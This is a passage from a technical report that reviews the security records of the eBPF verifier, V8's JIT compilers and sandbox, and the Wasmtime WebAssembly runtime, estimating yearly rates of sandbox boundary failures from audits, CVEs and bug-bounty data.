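In 2024 the eBPF Foundation, an industry group that promotes the technology, paid the security company NCC Group to review the verifier's source code. The reviewers first identified what the verifier is supposed to guarantee, then examined its main logic for ways around those guarantees (Brown 2024, *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF*). They did not review most of the code that runs after a program passes verification, including the JIT compilers and helpers.

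The auditors found several flaws. The most serious would have let a privileged attacker read and write any kernel memory, and the developers fixed it. NCC Group judged the eBPF community highly effective at finding bugs and efficient at fixing them, but recommended simplifying complicated functions and documenting what the verifier enforces. The foundation paid for the audit and Brown's account is its press release, so the praise calls for some caution. The findings are stronger evidence, because a sponsor has no reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product.

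The audit did not find every vulnerability. In July 2025, a researcher called Van1sh reported 11 more eBPF vulnerabilities at once to the kernel's security team, as Solar Designer (2025) recounts in *Linux kernel*. The batch is a good example of clustering.

The eBPF verifier rejects most random programs, so a fuzzer may never reach the code that runs accepted ones. Google's Buzzer concentrates on testing the verifier. Another fuzzer, BRF, generates programs that are more likely to pass, so that it can test that code.

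Chen and colleagues tested a third, Syzkaller, the basis of Syzbot. They ran it for 72 hours on eight virtual machines with Linux 5.10, the version with the most known defects in their collection. Syzkaller reached code in the verifier, the JIT compiler and the runtime, but its findings were concentrated in a few kinds of runtime failure. A fuzzer can run a faulty line of code many times without creating the conditions that expose the fault, so a run that finds no bugs is weak evidence of safety even if it reaches most of the code.

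Google also pays for working attacks on the Linux kernel through a programme called kernelCTF. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that researchers at Seoul National University received $92,337 for an attack using a flaw called Bad Epoll, which was not in eBPF. The payment suggests what a kernel exploit is worth, but it helps little in estimating eBPF's failure rate, because participants can use any route into the kernel and may ignore eBPF if another route is easier.

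### Proving that the range rules are sound

Testing can only show that the verifier is right about the programs tested, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. The verifier needs a rule for each arithmetic operation that calculates the range of the result from the ranges of the inputs. If A and B are the input ranges and A ⊕ B is the range that the verifier's addition rule produces, the rule is sound if

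a + b is in A ⊕ B for every a in A and every b in B.

If a and b both lie between 0 and 7, for example, the rule for a + b should give 0 to 14. But computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a sum that is too large to fit wraps around to a small number. With 8 bits, the largest number is 255, so 250 + 10 gives 4. A rule that only added the limits would be wrong when the sum wraps around. The verifier has to get this right for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and for numbers that can be negative. *SafeBPF* (2024) gives CVE-2021-3490, an error in the verifier's tracking of 32-bit arithmetic, as an example of what can go wrong.

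The verifier also tracks each bit of a number as 0, 1 or unknown, a representation researchers call tristate numbers. For example, if a number is a multiple of 4 below 16, its last four bits are "??00", so it can only be 0, 4, 8 or 12. A range of 0 to 12 would also allow values such as 5. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) includes proofs for these calculations, and the kernel has adopted part of the work.

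Proving a rule sound on paper doesn't guarantee that programmers implemented it correctly. Agni, a tool from the same line of research, therefore checks the range analysis in the kernel's code. *Keel* (2026) cites a conference talk on the use of Agni in eBPF's automated tests, which can catch an unsound rule when a developer changes the code. It also cites work from 2024 on repairing rules that were unsound but had caused no known problem.

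*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) deals with paths that no real run of a program could take. On such a path, the verifier's records may contradict each other, for example when a value's recorded minimum is greater than its maximum. The paper cites a warning about such a contradiction from a test version of Linux 6.19.

These proofs cover only part of the verifier. Chen and colleagues looked for the causes of 642 defects, of which 114 were in the verifier. Thirty of the 114 concerned ranges and similar reasoning about numbers. The others included 29 errors about addresses and their types, 21 in pruning and related steps, and 14 in the verifier's assumptions about what helpers do. Perfect range analysis would have prevented roughly a quarter of the verifier defects and about 5% of all 642.

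A proof of the arithmetic rules can miss even a range error. In the BellSoft example, the verifier kept only the values common to two ranges, which is a sound operation, but it did so in the wrong place. Kim's flaw arose between the verifier and the compiler, so separate proofs about each could have missed it. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had comprehensively investigated whether the whole verifier was sound. The verifier's many features make this a huge task, and developers change its code with every kernel release.

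*Keel* instead uses proof-carrying code, in which the person who submits a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the kernel only checks the proof. Checking a proof is comparatively simple, even when finding one is hard, so the checker can be small enough for researchers to prove it correct. The kernel's safety would still depend on a correct definition of "safe", and on the helpers, maps and compiler behaving as the proof assumes.

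### The ban on unprivileged loading

For several years, Linux let unprivileged users, meaning those without administrator rights, load some types of eBPF program. The verifier therefore had to protect the kernel even from malicious users. In August 2019, Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, argued on a kernel mailing list that there should be "no unprivileged bpf at all".

Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf*, gave two main reasons. Protecting the kernel from malicious programs had required a lot of complicated code, particularly against processor side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. Starovoitov had also seen no real use for unprivileged loading in all those years. Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, replied that Linux should maintain a real difference between administrators and ordinary users. He expected that developers of ordinary programs would eventually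 want to use eBPF to restrict those programs' access to the kernel. Nine days later, the discussion in *bpf* (2019) turned to Daniel Borkmann's point that unprivileged loading had at least one publicly known use.

Borkmann later wrote the option that turned unprivileged loading off by default. An administrator could turn unprivileged loading back on, or trusted applications could receive a specific permission to use eBPF (Borkmann, *bpf*). In 2021, a Canonical developer adapted the option for Ubuntu (*bpf*, the message with the adapted code). That October, Gupta (2021), in *bpf*, proposed making the ban the kernel's default, to reduce the risk of side-channel attacks and to match what many distributions were already doing. The change entered the first test release of Linux 5.16. SUSE also updated the settings for its own kernels, because the new default did not change its existing settings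 (openSUSE, *config*).

So, by default, the maintainers no longer rely on the verifier for its hardest task, which is to contain programs from people who may be trying to break out. This is stronger evidence than any single CVE, because it is the judgement of the people who know the verifier best. However, their immediate reason was side channels rather than a failure of range tracking or pruning, and there were too few known uses to justify the risk. A lab offering remote access would also be relying on its sandbox to contain programs from potentially hostile users, but it would have users who need that access, so it could reasonably accept more risk than the kernel developers did.

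eBPF remains in wide use, and its verifier is valuable when the people loading programs are trusted, because it catches honest mistakes that could otherwise crash or corrupt the kernel. Huang and colleagues found that only 1.6% to 3.7% of the memory operations in public eBPF programs could not be fully proved safe. NCC Group noted that Linux's privileges limit the damage from verifier flaws. For example, the ban stops unprivileged users from carrying out Kim's attack. However, the verifier's success with trusted users is weak evidence that it can stop malicious ones. An attacker would look for the odd programs that expose a verifier flaw, which honest developers rarely write.

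eBPF's record also does not apply directly to a service that runs tensor operations. The eBPF verifier checks every memory access before a program runs, partly to make programs faster. A restricted interpreter can instead check each index when the program uses it, which is somewhat slower but avoids range tracking and pruning. The interpreter would still need correct code to carry out the permitted operations, and about two-thirds of the eBPF defects that Chen and colleagues collected were in the code that programs use after passing the verifier.

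## Browser JIT compilers: JavaScript made fast

Linux could bar untrusted users from eBPF, but a browser has to run strangers' code because almost every web page comes with a program, usually written in JavaScript. The browser must let that program animate a menu or check a form without letting it read the user's files or the page open in the next tab.

A browser runs these programs in its JavaScript engine. Chrome and Microsoft Edge both use an engine called V8. JavaScript has no way to name a memory address. Scripts work with numbers, text, lists and objects, and the engine decides where in memory to keep them. A script can therefore reach memory it shouldn't only if the engine has a bug.

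### From interpreting to compiling

V8 first translates a script into bytecode, which an interpreter runs one instruction at a time. This is slow, partly because JavaScript programmers don't declare types, such as number or text. The expression a + b adds a and b if they are numbers but joins them if they are text, so the interpreter has to check their types every time it reaches the plus sign.

Browsers began using JIT compilers in 2008 to speed up JavaScript, according to *Super Duper Secure Mode* (Norman, 2021), a post from a Microsoft team that works on Edge security. A JIT compiler optimizes a function on the assumption that it will keep receiving the types it has received so far. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by security researchers at Calif, illustrates this with a function that adds its two inputs.

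| Calls to the function | What V8 does |
|---|---|
| The first calls, all with whole numbers | Interprets the function and records the types |
| Many more calls with whole numbers | Compiles a fast version for whole numbers, with a check on the inputs |
| A call with text | The check fails, and V8 goes back to interpreting |

The compiled version of an addition can be little more than the processor's own "add" instruction. V8 has several compilers, including Maglev, which compiles quickly, and TurboFan, which takes longer but produces faster code for the functions that run most often. If a compiler's assumption turns out to be wrong, the program only runs more slowly, provided that the check that catches the error is still there.

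### How a safety check disappears

Checks take time, so the compilers remove any they can show are unnecessary. For example, if a function has just read entry 5 of a list, the engine has already confirmed that entry 5 exists, so a second check before writing to it looks redundant.

In a simplified example from the V8 team, a function goes through a list, converts each entry to a number, and replaces some of the numbers with words. But JavaScript lets a script supply its own code for this conversion, and that code could shorten the list before the function writes to it. Unless the function checks the list's length again, it would then write past the end of the list, into memory that may hold something else. Better fuzzers and more careful programmers have made this particular mistake very rare, but the team says V8's flaws are still mostly subtle logic errors like this one.

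A compiler can also be wrong about the range of a number. Glazunov, of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, describes a 2019 case. V8's compiler assumed an upper limit on how many inputs a function could receive, but one way of calling functions did not enforce that limit. The compiler could therefore remove a check that was needed. The developers fixed the flaw by widening the range the compiler assumed.

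This is nearly the same error as the eBPF verifier computing too narrow a range, except that V8 then deletes the check that would have stopped a bad memory access. In both cases, each instruction in the untrusted program may be ordinary, so reviewing the list of permitted operations would not reveal the problem.

Rewriting the engine in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not solve the problem either. Rust prevents many memory errors in code that programmers write, but the faulty code here is machine code that the compiler produces while the page runs. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025), a study that covers V8's defences, makes the same point about newer protections built into processors.

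### The flaws that attackers have used

Chrome's record includes flaws that attackers have used in real attacks, which were mostly missing from eBPF's. By 10 November 2026, Google had fixed eight Chrome zero-days that year, meaning flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the fix came out. Four of them were in V8, one from March, one from June and two from September (Paganini, 2026, *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026*). The eighth zero-day was in the code that handles XML (Kovacs, 2026, *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*).

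The total for 2025 was also eight, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026), which gives no separate count for V8. According to the V8 team, every Chrome exploit caught in use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that handles web pages, and 60% of the flaws responsible were in V8.

Attackers exploited four V8 flaws in a little over ten months, or about 4.7 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one exploited flaw in any given year is 99%. Four events give only a rough estimate, but even at the low end of the 95% interval, about 1.3 a year, the chance is 72%. If the engine itself counts as the sandbox, the real rate of boundary failures must be higher, because the count includes only flaws that attackers used and somebody noticed.

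Counts of exploited flaws are also distorted. Explaining an earlier rise, Google noted that the public record showed no zero-day attacks on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome and Edge, from 2015 to 2018, though it did not believe there had been none. Browser makers had since become more open about attacks, and investigators had become better at finding them. Chrome's defences had also improved, so an attacker now needed two or more flaws to do what had once taken one. The same number of successful attacks would then produce a higher count, even though the browser had become harder to attack.

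About half of V8's exploited flaws involve its compilers. Norman found that roughly 45% of the CVEs issued for V8 after 2019 were related to the JIT, and cited an analysis by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which found that over half of the Chrome exploits used by attackers relied on a JIT flaw. The V8 team later estimated that roughly half of discovered and exploited flaws were in the compilers. Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* gives a figure of about 50% for the V8 flaws that attackers are known to have used. These estimates probably rest on many of the same flaws, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but no source gives a very different figure.

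At least one of the four V8 zero-days from 2026 fits the pattern. The researcher who reported it on 4 August said it was in both Maglev and TurboFan, according to Security Affairs' *Google fixes the sixth actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* (2026). Google released the fix in September.

Glazunov's 2021 account shows why attackers like JIT flaws. Early in 2020, Project Zero discovered a "watering hole" attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code on websites that the intended victims are likely to visit. The attacker had used four flaws in Chrome, all in V8's JIT compilers, and at least three were zero-days. JIT flaws gave the attacker a great deal of control over memory. They were also nearly interchangeable, so the attacker could reuse much of the work on one exploit in the next.

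The attacker had plenty of flaws to choose from. An exploit for one flaw worked on Chrome 60 to 63. When a minor change in Chrome 64 broke it, the attacker switched to another flaw, then later returned to the first with a new exploit. Google did not fix that first flaw until 2020, about two years after Chrome 64 came out. Outside researchers had independently found three of the four flaws and reported them to Google, which suggests that skilled people looking at the same compiler tend to find the same weaknesses. However, this evidence comes from a single attacker and covers only the exploits that Project Zero recovered.

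### What Google pays for

Google also pays researchers to report flaws in Chrome. It reported paying $2.1 million for 359 reports in 2023 (Google's *Vulnerability Reward Program*, 2024) and $3.4 million for 337 reports in 2024 (Google, 2025), so the average payment rose from about $5,800 to about $10,100. The total passed $3.7 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. These figures cover the whole browser, and many of the reports did not involve V8.

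In 2023 Google offered extra money for V8 flaws that had long been in Chrome. One researcher received $30,000 for a JIT flaw present since at least version 91, released in 2021. As with eBPF, a flaw can remain for years in code that many experts examine.

A programme called v8CTF comes closer to a record that would give a reliable failure rate. Google launched it in October 2023 and modelled it on the company's rewards for Linux kernel exploits (*Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud*, 2023). Researchers receive $10,000 for a working exploit of V8, whether or not they found the flaw themselves. The exploit must finish within five minutes and succeed at least 80% of the time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud*. Several exploits could use the same flaw, so the number of payments would not equal the number of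 boundary failures. Google's review of 2023 announces the programme but does not give the number of exploits it had paid for.

An unclaimed reward is weak evidence that a browser is secure. In 2023 Google offered three times its normal reward for the first full chain, a set of flaws that together break out of the browser, and nobody claimed it. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* records that Google changed the structure and size of its Chrome rewards in August 2024 to encourage deeper research. By 2025 Google was paying $250,000 for full chains. Chrome is unlikely to have become much weaker in two years, so the 2023 prize probably went unclaimed more because of the reward's size and the effort required than because Chrome had no flaws.

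### Browsers without the JIT

Several browsers now let people turn the JIT off, which provides a natural experiment on the effect of simplicity. Scripts can still use all of JavaScript, but much simpler machinery runs them.

Norman's team started an experiment of this kind in Edge in August 2021. The Record's *Microsoft silently enables Super Duper Secure Mode for Edge* reports that the mode reached the ordinary version of Edge that November with two settings. "Balanced" turned the JIT off only on sites the user did not usually visit, and "Strict" turned it off everywhere. The feature is now called enhanced security. The 2021 experiment did not support WebAssembly, but Microsoft has since added a slower interpreter for it. Microsoft is still testing the mode, so some users may find it on by default.

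Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 for the small number of people whom governments or their suppliers might target with spyware. Apple's announcement, quoted in *Apple's Lockdown Mode* (Schneier, 2022), said the mode disables the web browser's JIT unless the user exempts a trusted site. Apple now says only that the mode blocks "certain complex web technologies" and that some sites may load slowly or not work correctly.

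| Mode | What it removes | Reported cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Edge's enhanced security | JIT compilation | Up to 58% lower benchmark scores; pages about 17% slower to load in the tests that got worse |
| Apple's Lockdown Mode | JIT compilation and, in 2022 tests, WebAssembly | Up to 95% lower benchmark scores |
| Chrome's optimizer setting | V8's higher-level compilers | Slower performance on some websites |

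The Edge figures are Norman's from 2021, and the Lockdown Mode figures come from an engineer's tests reported by 9to5Mac. If scores are proportional to speed, a score 58% lower means the same work takes about 2.4 times as long, and a score 95% lower means it takes 20 times as long. But benchmarks concentrate on heavy computation. Most of Microsoft's tests of ordinary browsing showed no change, a few showed improvements in power or memory use, and startup was no slower. Norman also said, anecdotally, that users rarely noticed the difference.

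A service that runs tensor operations might lose even less. A restricted interpreter like NNsight's original server works through a short list of steps, each of which starts a large calculation in code that is already compiled. Reading the list takes little time compared with the calculations, so a lab that built such a service probably wouldn't need a JIT.

The evidence on flaws avoided is less direct than the evidence on speed. The estimates of about half come from classifying past flaws, not from comparing attacks on people with the JIT turned off and people with it on. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because people who choose Lockdown Mode are often the ones sophisticated attackers most want to reach.

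If turning the JIT off did halve the rate of exploited V8 flaws, from 4.7 a year to about 2.3, the chance of at least one in a year would fall only from 99% to 90%. Halving the number of flaws is a large improvement for a company that has to fix them, as Norman emphasised, because it means fewer emergency updates. It makes much less difference to an owner who must avoid even one failure.

A determined attacker could also turn to the flaws that remain. Attackers have favoured JIT flaws partly because they are convenient, so the past share probably overstates how many attacks turning off the JIT would prevent. But turning it off also makes the remaining flaws harder to exploit. A JIT compiler has to create new machine code while a page runs, which conflicts with some operating system and processor protections. With the JIT off, Edge can use Arbitrary Code Guard, which stops a process from creating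 new machine code, and hardware-enforced stack protection, which makes it harder to divert a program from its proper sequence of steps. Microsoft includes both in the current mode.

### What remains in the plain interpreter

The other half of V8's exploited flaws were in the interpreter, the parser that reads the script, the garbage collector that frees unused memory, and the built-in functions that scripts call. The shortened-list flaw in the V8 team's example could occur in any of these functions, because a programmer, like a compiler, can wrongly decide that a check is unnecessary.

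A memory-safe language would help with these parts. It would probably have caught the error in a function a programmer wrote, but not in one a JIT compiled. The V8 team accepts that removing the JIT compilers and rewriting the rest in a memory-safe language "could work", but this would make the engine 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse for heavy computation. The team considers that too great a slowdown for a browser.

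So the experiment supports a narrower version of the simplicity claim. Simpler machinery removed a large share of the known flaws, even though scripts could still perform all the same operations. The number of permitted operations is therefore a poor guide to the risk. The machinery that carries them out matters a great deal, and in V8 even the simpler half has produced a steady supply of exploited flaws.

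### Containing an engine that fails

V8's developers have stopped relying on the engine to be correct. *The V8 Sandbox* (2026), a conference talk, explains that they try to limit what an attacker can do after a compiler makes a mistake, rather than prove the whole series of compiler steps correct. In *Sandboxing V8*, Groß describes the result as three barriers. An attacker needs a flaw in V8, a way out of the V8 sandbox, and then a way out of Chrome's own sandbox.

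The V8 sandbox protects the rest of the process from V8's heap, the memory where V8 keeps a script's objects. Its designers assume that an attacker can already read and change anything in the heap. Such an attacker would normally change a pointer, which is a stored memory address, to point somewhere more valuable. The sandbox therefore replaces pointers with offsets, which are distances from the start of a reserved region of memory. An offset has 40 bits and the region is 2⁴⁰ bytes (one terabyte) long, so any offset the attacker writes leads to an address inside the region. For objects outside the region, V8 stores only an index into a protected table that contains the real addresses.

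This slows typical work by about 1% or less, far less than turning off the JIT does. It is also easier to test than the engine, because developers can give a test program full control of the heap and check whether it can affect anything outside the heap.

The sandbox can still fail when code outside it uses a number stored inside without checking it. An attacker might change the recorded length of a list and cause outside code to write past the end of its own memory. The V8 team says nearly all the failures found by early 2024 were simple mistakes of this kind, which ordinary memory-safety tools can prevent. That is the main reason to hope the sandbox will prove more reliable than the engine, although the team had few cases to go on. Chrome began offering rewards for ways around the sandbox with version 123, which the team compared to a "beta" release. By November 2024, Google had enough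 reports to publish them as a resource for other researchers. Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* describes adding the V8 sandbox to a cloud service that runs customers' code.

Chrome's outer barrier is the renderer process, a separate program that handles web pages and has very few privileges, so taking it over does not by itself give an attacker the user's files. On desktop computers, Chrome also gives each website its own renderer process, an arrangement called Site Isolation. Before that, a single flaw could be enough to steal a user's secrets from another website. Google now says that one flaw is "almost never sufficient to do anything really bad". Attackers do sometimes escape the renderer, though. Google cites a flaw in a feature called Portals, which it fixed three days after an employee discovered it.

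Google reasons that some security flaws are inevitable, so the browser's overall design and the speed of repairs often matter more than any one flaw. An attacker who breaks V8 gets into a process from which the designers have tried to remove anything valuable. A lab that ran a restricted interpreter in the same process as a model's weights would be relying on the interpreter alone, so V8's record as a single barrier would be a fairer comparison than the whole browser's record.

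The extra barriers increase the work an attack requires. In Calif's 2026 account, three people working part-time, with help from the AI systems Gemini, Claude and Codex, took about three months to build a working chain of five Chrome flaws, for which Google paid $117,000 in rewards. The person who found the flaws had virtually no background in browser research. According to Calif, leading companies in the field would previously have needed six months to a year, working almost full-time.

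If part-time means about 20 hours a week, the team spent roughly 800 hours, or about 160 for each flaw, including the work of making the chain reliable. Teams that spend three months finding nothing seldom write about it, so the average time per flaw across all attempts is probably higher. But a capable attacker would easily have the resources for several such attempts.

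## WebAssembly runtimes: a small language designed for confinement

V8's compilers are complicated partly because JavaScript is hard to run quickly. WebAssembly, which the main browser makers introduced in 2017, is a much simpler language. Compilers translate programs in C, Rust and other languages into it, and a browser can then run them at close to full speed. Its designers assumed that the programs would come from strangers, so of the four technologies, WebAssembly is the one for which the simplicity claim is most likely to hold.

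Many of the programs that run WebAssembly code, called runtimes, work outside the browser. One of the best known is Wasmtime, which comes from the Bytecode Alliance, whose members include Mozilla, Akamai and F5. The cloud company Fastly uses Wasmtime to run its customers' code, according to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026). Developers call the WebAssembly program the guest and the software around it the host.

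### How WebAssembly confines a program

The first version of WebAssembly had fewer than 200 instructions, compared with 217 tensor operations in NNsight's original design. WebAssembly's instructions do arithmetic on a few types of number, move values to and from memory, and control the order of steps. No instruction opens a file or contacts another computer. A formal specification defines mathematically which programs are valid and what each instruction does, so developers can test whether two runtimes both give the correct answer.

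The runtime validates a guest before running it, and can do so in one pass through the program. Every instruction must receive the types of number it requires, every call must match the function it calls, and every jump must lead to a place the program has marked. Validation does not predict which memory addresses the guest will use, so it needs neither the range tracking nor the pruning that caused so many flaws in the eBPF verifier.

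The runtime deals with addresses while the guest runs. Each guest normally has one linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from 0, and can refer to a byte in it only by its number. If the block is M bytes long and the guest wants to read n bytes at index i plus a fixed offset o, the read is within bounds if

i + o + n ≤ M.

A guest that tries to read or write outside its linear memory stops with an error. The guest's machine code and the record of where each function should return lie outside linear memory, so the guest cannot address them.

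A comparison before every read and write takes time, so runtimes often use guard pages instead. In ordinary WebAssembly, i and o are both below 2³², so their sum is below 2³³, which is 8 gigabytes. The runtime can reserve that whole range of addresses and mark everything beyond M as forbidden. The processor then stops any access to a forbidden address.

A guest that can only calculate is of limited use, so the host can provide host functions, which are functions in the host's code that the guest may call. A standard set called WASI covers files, clocks and network connections. Host functions are the only legitimate way out of the sandbox, and the host controls which ones are available.

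### When the runtime checks one address and uses another

The language itself has held up well. In 2018, the computer scientist Conrad Watt found several problems in the specification while checking the language's safety proof by machine. But the flaws listed in GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package*, which covers 2021 to April 2026, are all in the software that implements WebAssembly, not in the definition of the language.

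Much of that software is a compiler. Wasmtime translates guests into machine code with Cranelift, its default compiler, or with Winch, a newer one that users have to select. The compiler must produce both the bounds check and the instruction that reads the memory, and both involve calculating an address. If the two calculations give different addresses, a guest can pass the check with one and then read from the other.

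As a simplified example, suppose again that numbers have 8 bits and wrap around after 255, and that a guest has 160 bytes of memory. The guest multiplies 100 by 4 and reads the byte at the resulting address. The correct address is 400 − 256 = 144.

| Step | Calculation | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds check | 100 × 4, with wrap-around | 144, within the 160 bytes |
| Correct read | 100 × 4, with wrap-around | 144 |
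| Read after a compiler error | 100 × 4, without wrap-around | 400, outside the sandbox |

Compilers make this kind of mistake because many processors can multiply, add and read memory in a single instruction. That instruction is faster than separate ones, but the compiler must establish that it gives the same result in every case before using it.

One of the two critical flaws of April 2026 was an error of this type. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the advisory, describes a faulty test in Cranelift for ARM64 processors. The test was meant to determine when Cranelift could combine a shift (a multiplication by a power of two) with a read. It was sometimes wrong, so a guest could pass the bounds check and then read or write the host's memory.

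Guard pages can fail for a similar reason. In 2023, Cranelift sometimes calculated 35-bit addresses, although WebAssembly's rules allow only 33 bits. The bug affected x86-64 processors, the type in most servers. A guest could therefore reach up to 32 gigabytes from the start of its memory, while Wasmtime's default settings protected about 6. The developers had sized the guard pages assuming that Cranelift would stay within 33 bits.

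As with the flaws in V8's compilers, the guest could trigger either error using only permitted instructions, and even a review of the specification would not have revealed them.

### Wasmtime's record by year

The next table sorts the Wasmtime CVEs listed by Debian's security team according to the descriptions in their advisories. A flaw counts as a boundary failure if it could let a guest reach outside its sandbox under at least some settings. The last column covers crashes, wrong answers and errors that only the host's programmers can trigger.

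| CVE year | CVEs | Boundary failures | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2026, to 20 November | 56 | at least 15 | up to 41 |

The count of boundary failures includes some debatable cases. One flaw from 2023 mattered only in copies of Wasmtime built with a particular version of the Rust compiler. RustSec's *Advisories for package 'wasmtime'* rates its severity as low, whereas vuln.today's *Wasmtime* rates it 8.8 out of 10. Another, from 2024, depended on several events happening in an unlucky order.

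There were eleven boundary failures from 2021 to 2025, or 2.2 a year (95% interval 1.1 to 3.9). This implies an 89% chance of at least one failure in a given year (67% to 98%). The yearly rate is not far below the rough figure of three a year for the eBPF verifier.

Wasmtime's clean security record for 2025 would have misled anyone who relied on it. The security releases that year fixed nothing above low severity, from the one announced in July (Volosatovs, 2025, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-07-18*) to the one announced in November (Crichton, 2025, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-11-11*). But the list of affected versions shows that the code by then already contained all seven of the boundary failures fixed in April 2026, which nobody had found yet.

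### The April 2026 audit

In the spring of 2026, Wasmtime developers at Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego spent three weeks using language models to look for security flaws. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), several AI agents analysed the code most important for security, mainly the two compilers and the sections of the runtime where programmers had switched off some of Rust's safety checks. The agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw.

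The search found 11 security flaws, and a user found a twelfth, of low severity, during ordinary work. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) gave users three days' notice, and the project then released fixes for all 12 together. The 12 advisories were three times as many as the project published in all of 2025. Two were critical, seven moderate and three low. The project had previously published only two critical advisories.

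| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws the models found | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|
| Winch | 4 | Reading and writing host memory |
| Cranelift | 2 | Reading and writing host memory |
| Passing text between components | 3 | Writing outside linear memory |
| Rest of the runtime | 2 | Leaking one guest's memory to the next |

Seven of the 12 were boundary failures, but the default settings protected most users. Three were in Winch, which users have to choose. Two others, including the critical one in Cranelift, could be exploited only if an operator had changed protective settings. The remaining two involved text, and with default settings they would normally hit a guard page and crash the host. Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common combination in production and the one that gets the most scrutiny.

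Some of that protection was luck. Users with the default settings escaped the critical Cranelift flaw because Wasmtime's defences against Spectre, a family of processor side channels, kept the compiler from producing the faulty combination of instructions. Nobody had designed those defences to guard against compiler errors, and an operator who turned them off for speed would have had no reason to expect that doing so would expose the flaw.

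Wasmtime was unusually well tested. Most of it is in Rust, its developers audit the outside code they use, and they fuzz it continuously. But Google's free service for fuzzing open-source software has no ARM64 machines, so Wasmtime's compilers got only occasional fuzzing for ARM64. The developers had also tested whether components could exchange valid text, but not what happened when a guest supplied invalid text. They concluded that a fuzzer for invalid text could conceivably have found all three text flaws.

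The models found fewer new flaws after the first week and none after the second, but their search missed at least one critical flaw in Cranelift on ARM64, which the project disclosed in October and which vuln.today dates to 2020. When a search stops finding flaws, some may remain that its method cannot find.

### Host functions and the rest of 2026

The project continued to disclose boundary failures through the rest of the year. The table lists the date each advisory or CVE entry was published, and some fixes were available earlier.

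| Date | What went wrong | Location |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | A guest could empty a file that the host had barred it from changing | Host functions |
| 8 July | A guest could overwrite files that the host had marked as read-only | Host functions |
| 22 October | A guest could get out of its directory through links to other files | Host functions |
| 22 October | Directory listings leaked three bytes of host memory per entry | Host functions |
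| 22 October | A missing check let a guest overwrite part of the host's stack | Runtime |
| 23 October | A very large function could confuse the compiler's numbering of values | Cranelift, all processors |
| 23 October | A very large table of jumps could lead to the wrong code | Cranelift, ARM64 |
| 28 October | Renaming a link could move a host directory into the sandbox | Host functions |
| 4 December | Very long jumps could exceed the space for their distance | Cranelift |

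Five of the nine flaws were in host functions. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton and Hickey, 2026) rated the May flaw high severity. The July flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), arose because Wasmtime checked a guest's permissions for the directory but not for the individual file.

The worst of the five, rated 8.8 out of 10, was the escape through links, which RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* describes. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file or directory. A library that Wasmtime relies on mishandled these links when a slash followed the name, on macOS and on versions of Linux without a newer function for opening files safely. According to stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance*, a guest allowed to write in any one directory could then read and change every file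 that the host program could. Even perfect confinement of the guest's machine code would not have prevented this, because the host's own code opened the file.

An operator can avoid such flaws by not offering file functions, which a service for experiments on activations doesn't need. But the service still needs some host functions. WebAssembly programs do most of their work in simple instructions and call host functions only occasionally. In a tensor service like NNsight's original one, however, every operation the researcher requests is in effect a host function, a large piece of existing code that runs with the server's own privileges. The simplest part of WebAssembly therefore has the least in common with such a service.

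The two October flaws in Cranelift each scored 9.9. The Hacker News reported no known attacks and noted that an attacker would first need a vulnerable version of Wasmtime to compile a guest the attacker had chosen. Compiling guests chosen by outsiders is routine for a company that runs customers' code. The flaw in the numbering of values affected the default compiler on every type of processor, so the default settings no longer protected many of the users they had protected in April. Version 43.0.0, released by early April, did not have this flaw, but the older version 36, which the project still supported, had it until October.

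OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) gives the December flaw a score of 9.8. Like the October pair, it appears to involve a number inside the compiler that became too large for the space the programmers had given it. Ordinary programs rarely come near these limits, so neither everyday use nor a fuzzer that generates small programs will reveal the problem. Limiting the size of submitted programs would probably keep many such flaws from being triggered. The limit would barely affect users of a tensor service, because most experiments on activations are only a few lines long.

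WebAssembly has also become more complex. Since 2017 its designers have added 64-bit memories, automatic memory management, exceptions and a system for connecting components written in different languages. Of the 56 CVEs in Debian's list for 2026, 20 affect only version 46 or later, which was first released in the middle of that year. Nearly all of the 20 are crashes, and none is among the 15 boundary failures. But they show how quickly new features bring new flaws, even in a project that fuzzes its code and uses language models to look for bugs.

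### Other runtimes

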